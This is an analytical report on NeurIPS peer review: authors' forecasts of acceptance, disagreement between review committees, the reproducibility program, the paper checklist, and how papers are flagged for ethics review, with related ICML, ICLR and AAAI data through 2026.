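Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), a group of ten that includes all four program chairs, report the results in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. Shortly after the deadline, they asked everyone who had submitted a paper to estimate its chance of acceptance, and asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. After the first reviews, they asked authors whether their opinions of their papers had changed. They received 9,907 estimates, 27% of the possible number, covering about 70% of the papers.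 Only 12% responded to the question about changed opinions.

The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, although the question included NeurIPS's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. The rate that year was 25.8%. Estimates up to 35% were quite accurate, but higher estimates had no relation to what happened. A standard measure of such forecasts is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so lower scores are better. Writing 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Even people who knew the process well did much worse than that: authors whom NeurIPS had invited to be area chairs or senior area chairs scored 0.33, and those invited as reviewers scored 0.36. Women scored 0.44 and men 0.40, a small but statistically significant difference.

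Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, despite a promise of confidentiality. Uneven response rates are less of a concern for the estimates, because 27% of them were for papers that were later accepted, close to the overall acceptance rate.

Authors' rankings of their own papers are more informative about peer review. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, they had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. When two co-authors ranked the same two joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Co-authors know their work far better than reviewers do, so better-informed reviewers would probably remove only part of the disagreement between committees.

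The survey makes it likely that no single correct ranking exists, but does not prove it. Two papers by the same people may be closer in quality than two random submissions, which makes them harder to rank. A co-author may also favor the paper they did more of the work on. The 32% is not comparable with the 23% from the experiment, because the 32% concerns the order of two papers and the 23% concerns a yes-or-no decision on one.

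In about half of the survey responses, authors said the reviews had changed their opinion of their paper. In more than 30% of the responses about rejected papers, they said their opinion had improved.

The co-authors' disagreement also matters for a proposal to correct review scores using authors' rankings of their own papers, because the proposal treats those rankings as reliable. ICML adopted a cautious version in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a large gap between an author's ranking and the review scores only flags a paper for extra attention from area chairs. There is some reason to think this will help, even though co-authors often disagree about the rankings. In data that ICML cited for the policy, authors had ranked 17 of the 22 most-cited papers highest among their own submissions, and their rankings predicted citations better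 than review scores did.

### Evidence since 2021

Huang writes that the 2014 and 2021 experiments are still the only direct measurements of how far a decision depends on the choice of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS have since more than tripled, to 30,709 in 2026. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs wrote that growth makes reviewing noisier because they must recruit less experienced people and cover more topics. They may be right, but people believed the same before the 2021 experiment, which did not support it. The 2025 conference was no more selective than earlier ones, accepting 24.5% of papers, and the chairs reported that limited venue space played a negligible role.

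The best evidence on the trend is indirect. Huang took public scores for 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, and then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend as submissions grew about 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, compared with an actual rate of 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers. The ICLR estimates are therefore probably a few percentage points too low, but that error matters less for the trend than for the level of disagreement.

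Conferences have begun to limit submissions, but a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues suggests that this will not help much. ICLR's cap for 2027 is 20 papers per author, and fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded it in the previous cycle. A separate ICLR rule restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. In the simulation, this rule blocked 3.6% of papers, mostly by newcomers, and the accepted papers were no better.

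AI could change consistency more than any of these rules. *APRES* (2026) repeats the two-committee comparison with language models as reviewers and finds that they disagree less than the human committees of 2021, especially when both committees use models from the same family. Closely related models are likely to share mistakes, so we would expect them to agree more even if they judged papers badly. Human committees whose reviewers consult the same model could also agree more often without necessarily choosing better papers. Some reviewers use AI even after promising not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the AI rules they had accepted.

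Official trials have so far looked at the quality of reviews. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labeled AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so the AI reviews may have changed few decisions.

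In 2026 NeurIPS set up a randomized experiment in which reviewers work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind each one is. The experiment should show whether AI help improves a review, but not whether two committees would agree more often. To measure that, NeurIPS would have to send some papers to two committees again, and a sample as large as the one in 2021 would now be only about 3% of submissions.

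## Rules observed in use: reproducibility, the paper checklist and ethics review

The consistency experiment included a comparison, but the rules Beygelzimer helped introduce at NeurIPS applied to every author at once. The evidence about the rules' effects is therefore weaker and comes mostly from counting what authors and reviewers did after each change.

### The 2019 reproducibility program

A result is reproducible if other people get about the same numbers when they repeat the experiment with the same data and code. In machine learning they often can't, sometimes because the original researchers did not share their code or left out important settings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), which has Beygelzimer as one of its eight authors, describes what NeurIPS did about this in 2019.

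The program had three parts. NeurIPS expected accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm to come with code, but did not require it. All authors had to fill in a checklist about their methods, first at submission and again with the final version. Volunteers, many of them on university courses, then chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results.

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy probably helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much. At ICML, which had just introduced its own policy encouraging code, 67% of accepted papers had code in 2019, so either both policies worked or researchers were starting to share more code anyway. The 2018 figure is also not a clean baseline, because NeurIPS had already tried an early version of the checklist on that year's accepted papers. To isolate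 the effect, NeurIPS would have had to apply the policy to a random half of the papers.

Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and those reviewers gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues took this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors, but the inference is weak because a reviewer who likes a paper may well think better of its checklist.

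Some answers were odd. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported, but for 36% they said error bars, which show how much a result might vary, did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so theoretical work can't account for most of that 36%.

Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 of their reports went through review. The organizers chose not to calculate a success rate because most reports had mixed findings, so the exercise gives no estimate of how many NeurIPS results can be reproduced. The group acknowledged that it had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved.

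### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, when Beygelzimer was not a program chair, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact section covering good and bad consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, thought this could lead researchers to notice risks earlier and give policymakers more time to respond. They also feared shallow statements, resentment and a false sense of security. The requirement also came late, after the research was done.

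They had some reason to worry. A British research funder had once asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they felt unqualified to assess the risks.

The NeurIPS statements were uneven. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, but the shortest was "Not applicable" and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms. This is a crude measure, but the result fits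 their incentives, because admitting a serious harm could only hurt a paper's chances.

The 2021 program chairs replaced the required section with a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom in discussing these matters. A typical question is "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and can add a short justification. The chairs wrote that "no" was sometimes fine and not a reason for rejection, and that reviewers should reward candor about limitations and harms. They put the questions in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about them before finishing the work.

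The checklist still included a question about negative effects on society, but authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper or leave it out. Unlike the old section, the discussion counted toward the page limit, so the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

Far fewer authors wrote about impacts under the new rules. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9%). In 2020, about 90% of papers had at least attempted one. The search may have missed discussions that used other wording. The group checked 12 of the 1,566 remaining papers and found none, but with so small a sample, about a fifth of the remaining papers could still contain one, which would raise the 2021 share to just under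 half.

The drop may have happened because authors could use the page for results instead, but the page rule, the wording and the requirement all changed together. It is also unclear how much was lost, since some of the 2020 statements had little content. In a random sample of 231 statements from 2021, authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11% and carried one out in 2%. Many left the problem to the people who would use the method, to their subfield or to future research. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked only about harms.

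So the checklist probably gave authors the flexibility they had asked for, but also led to fewer discussions of harm. Unlike the 2020 rule, it also covers consent, data and limitations, an advantage these counts don't measure. Authors can usually give definite answers on those topics, which is much easier than forecasting how other people will use a general method in ten years.

### The Ethics Guidelines and the 2021 review

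The NeurIPS board also had the general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, form a committee to write public guidelines. Until then, authors had no official account of what might count as an ethical problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, by Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, presents the result. Its eight authors include researchers in AI ethics, two legal scholars and Ranzato. Beygelzimer is the only program chair, of four, among them.

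The guidelines have two parts:

- The first is about the effects of the research on society. Authors should consider, for example, whether a method could directly help someone injure living beings, or could seriously damage the environment.
- The second is about how researchers do the work. It covers reproducible methods and careful handling of data about people, including whether the data identify anyone or contain bias by gender, race or sexuality.

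Ethics review had begun as a small pilot in 2020. Only 13 papers, all with strong technical reviews, went to the ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. The four rejected papers may have had other faults, because Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

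In 2021 the chairs sent every flagged paper to ethics review, however weak it was technically. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, call the aim "educational, not prohibitive." Under that aim the wider net makes sense, since the authors of a weak paper can learn from comments too. The six authors are the two ethics review chairs and the four program chairs, so this is the organizers' own account, though a fairly self-critical one. The process ran as follows:

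1. The chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning.
2. Ordinary reviewers read the 9,122 submissions and could tick a box to flag a paper and name the kind of concern. They flagged 265 papers, or 2.9%. (Elsewhere the same account gives 264.)
3. An algorithm assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, matching their expertise to the concern. Each person got four or five papers.
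4. The ethics reviewers posted their comments and joined the discussion with the authors and the other reviewers. In all, 202 papers received two ethics reviews and 48 received one, which makes at least 452 reviews.
5. The ethics review chairs and program chairs took over the few serious cases. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight got in. They rejected one on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the changes before the final deadline.

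These figures are for the main conference. The new data sets track, which the organizers had at first left out, added ten flagged papers and one rejection partly on ethical grounds.

Common problems included software for faking faces or voices, surveillance, poor treatment of paid data labelers, and data sets that their creators had withdrawn. The ethics reviewers usually only wanted the authors to discuss the issue. Sometimes they recommended a different data set or further experiments.

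It is harder to tell whether the process educated anyone. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 reviews (31%), and some said they had improved their papers as a result. Liu and colleagues read the 96 ethics reviews that were public, which covered all the accepted papers but few of the rejected ones. Reviewers recommended adding material in two-thirds of these reviews and removing some in 6%. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 and in every case accepted at least part of the advice. In one exchange, authors agreed to drop 80 Million Tiny Images, an image collection that its creators had retracted, and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

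That is a good example of what the chairs hoped for. But the eight conditionally accepted papers were the only ones whose changes were checked before final acceptance. The other authors promised changes, and nobody has published a count of how many made them.

### Which papers got an ethics review

Flagging was the weakest part of the process. Only eight papers in the conference had flags from more than one reviewer. The 882 papers duplicated in the consistency experiment allow a better test, because two committees had the same chance to notice a problem. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged in both.

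If the flags had fallen at random, the expected overlap would have been

$$\frac{23 \times 22}{882} \approx 0.6$$

papers. An overlap of three or more would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so the flags were not pure noise. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. Whether a paper got an ethics review at all depended mostly on who happened to read it.

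The ethics reviewers agreed with each other much better. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in 35%, and they split on 26%. Two people who each saw an issue about half the time, independently of each other, would have split on 50%.

| Decision | Disagreement | Expected by chance | Improvement on chance |
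|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to flag a paper for ethics review | 4.4% | 5.0% | About a tenth |
| Whether to accept a paper | 23.0% | 35.1% | About a third |
| Whether a flagged paper has an ethical issue | 26% | 50% | About half |

The comparison is rough because only a few duplicated papers were flagged, and the ethics reviewers took part in shared discussions, which may have made their verdicts more alike. Still, it suggests that finding the right papers was a bigger problem than judging them. By this measure, the ethics reviewers did no worse than the committees that decided on acceptance.

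Reviewers agreed less about whether authors had acknowledged the issues, disagreeing on 35% of papers, compared with 46% expected by chance. The question may have confused them. In 35% of papers neither reviewer saw an issue, yet in 82% at least one reported that the authors had not acknowledged it. These figures total more than 100%, so at least one reviewer must sometimes have faulted authors for not acknowledging an issue that neither reviewer had found.

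Some reviewers mistakenly flagged papers for badly presented results or suspected plagiarism. Plagiarism was a matter for the program chairs, but the form had wrongly listed it as an example of an ethical issue. Such flags make it hard to interpret the low acceptance rate of flagged papers, 16% compared with 25.6% overall. Ethical concerns may have counted against these papers, but reviewers also flagged papers they already disliked.

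Reviewers also made the opposite mistake of not flagging papers that had ethical problems, which is worse because nobody knows how often it happened. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn data sets and for terms related to surveillance and biometric data, and found papers with clear ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged. There were probably others, because the search could find only problems that someone had thought to list.

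### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In its 2025 FAQ for authors, NeurIPS still required the checklist, did not require a broader-impact section, and referred authors to the 2021 post for the reasons. Both rules are the same in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook. As in 2021, ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases.

Later organizers also took up most of the 2021 recommendations on ethics review, some of them slowly.

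| Recommendation in 2021 | What NeurIPS did |
|---|---|
| Include the data sets track | Included from 2022 |
| Search automatically for common problems | Keyword search again in 2022; the ethics review rules for 2026 mention only flags by reviewers and area chairs |
| Give clearer standards for what counts as an issue | List of withdrawn data sets and draft Code of Ethics in 2022; final code in 2023 |
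| Revise the categories on the form | Plagiarism still listed in 2022; no longer a category by 2026 |
| Explain better which papers to flag | Reviewers had to name an area of concern from 2023; worked examples in 2026 |

The first year of changes did not fix the problems with ethics flagging. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022) that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, at least 103 of which had no apparent ethical issue. More than 112 flags had no explanation, and reviewers told the organizers they were still unsure what the flag was for. The data sets track had a higher share of real problems. Of its 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed issues, and four were serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

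In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*, NeurIPS reported 502 flagged papers across both tracks, or 3.8% of submissions. This was down from 4.4%, which the organizers took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The evidence for this is thin, because the main-track rate only fell from 3.5% to 3.2%, and with flags this unreliable, a small fall could mean that reviewers were less inclined to flag papers. The 2023 report also gives different totals for 2022 from those Luccioni and colleagues published, 362 instead of 419 in the main track, without explaining why. NeurIPS does not seem to have published comparable figures for 2024 or 2025.

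The 2026 rules are stricter than the 2021 guidelines in some respects. The Code of Ethics bans, among other things, research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and NeurIPS can withdraw a published paper that violates the code. Reviewers should now request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved true. If they are already sure of a serious problem, they should take it to the area chair instead.

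The narrower flag fits awkwardly with the educational aim of ethics review. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) still describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, with rejections rare and only for gross violations. But if reviewers follow the new instructions, authors whose papers have smaller problems will no longer get specialist advice, although most of the advice in 2021 was about such problems. NeurIPS may have narrowed the flag because of limited reviewer capacity. At the 2023 flag rate for the main track, the 30,709 submissions of 2026 would produce nearly 1,000 flagged papers. With two reviews per paper and the current maximum of five papers per person, NeurIPS would need about 400 ethics reviewers, nearly four times as many as in 2021. A narrower flag should reduce that number and the false alarms, but it can't help with papers whose problems nobody notices.

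### Statements of her own

Web searches found no statement by Beygelzimer alone on research ethics, AI safety or AI risk, though she may have signed an open letter or spoken at an event that the searches missed. She has published on these rules only with co-authors, so those publications are not evidence of her personal views.

The nearest thing to a statement on safety is *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Plenary Panels*, in which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and the other two program chairs announced public discussions on very large models, benchmarks and ethics. They noted that GPT-3 had shown unexpected behavior as a result of its size, and asked, "how can we ensure that systems behave as intended?" On ethics, they pointed out that most papers offer general methods, while harm tends to appear in later applications and to build up from many papers, so it is hard to trace to any one of them. They offered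 no answers, and wrote that there were many legitimate viewpoints on these questions.
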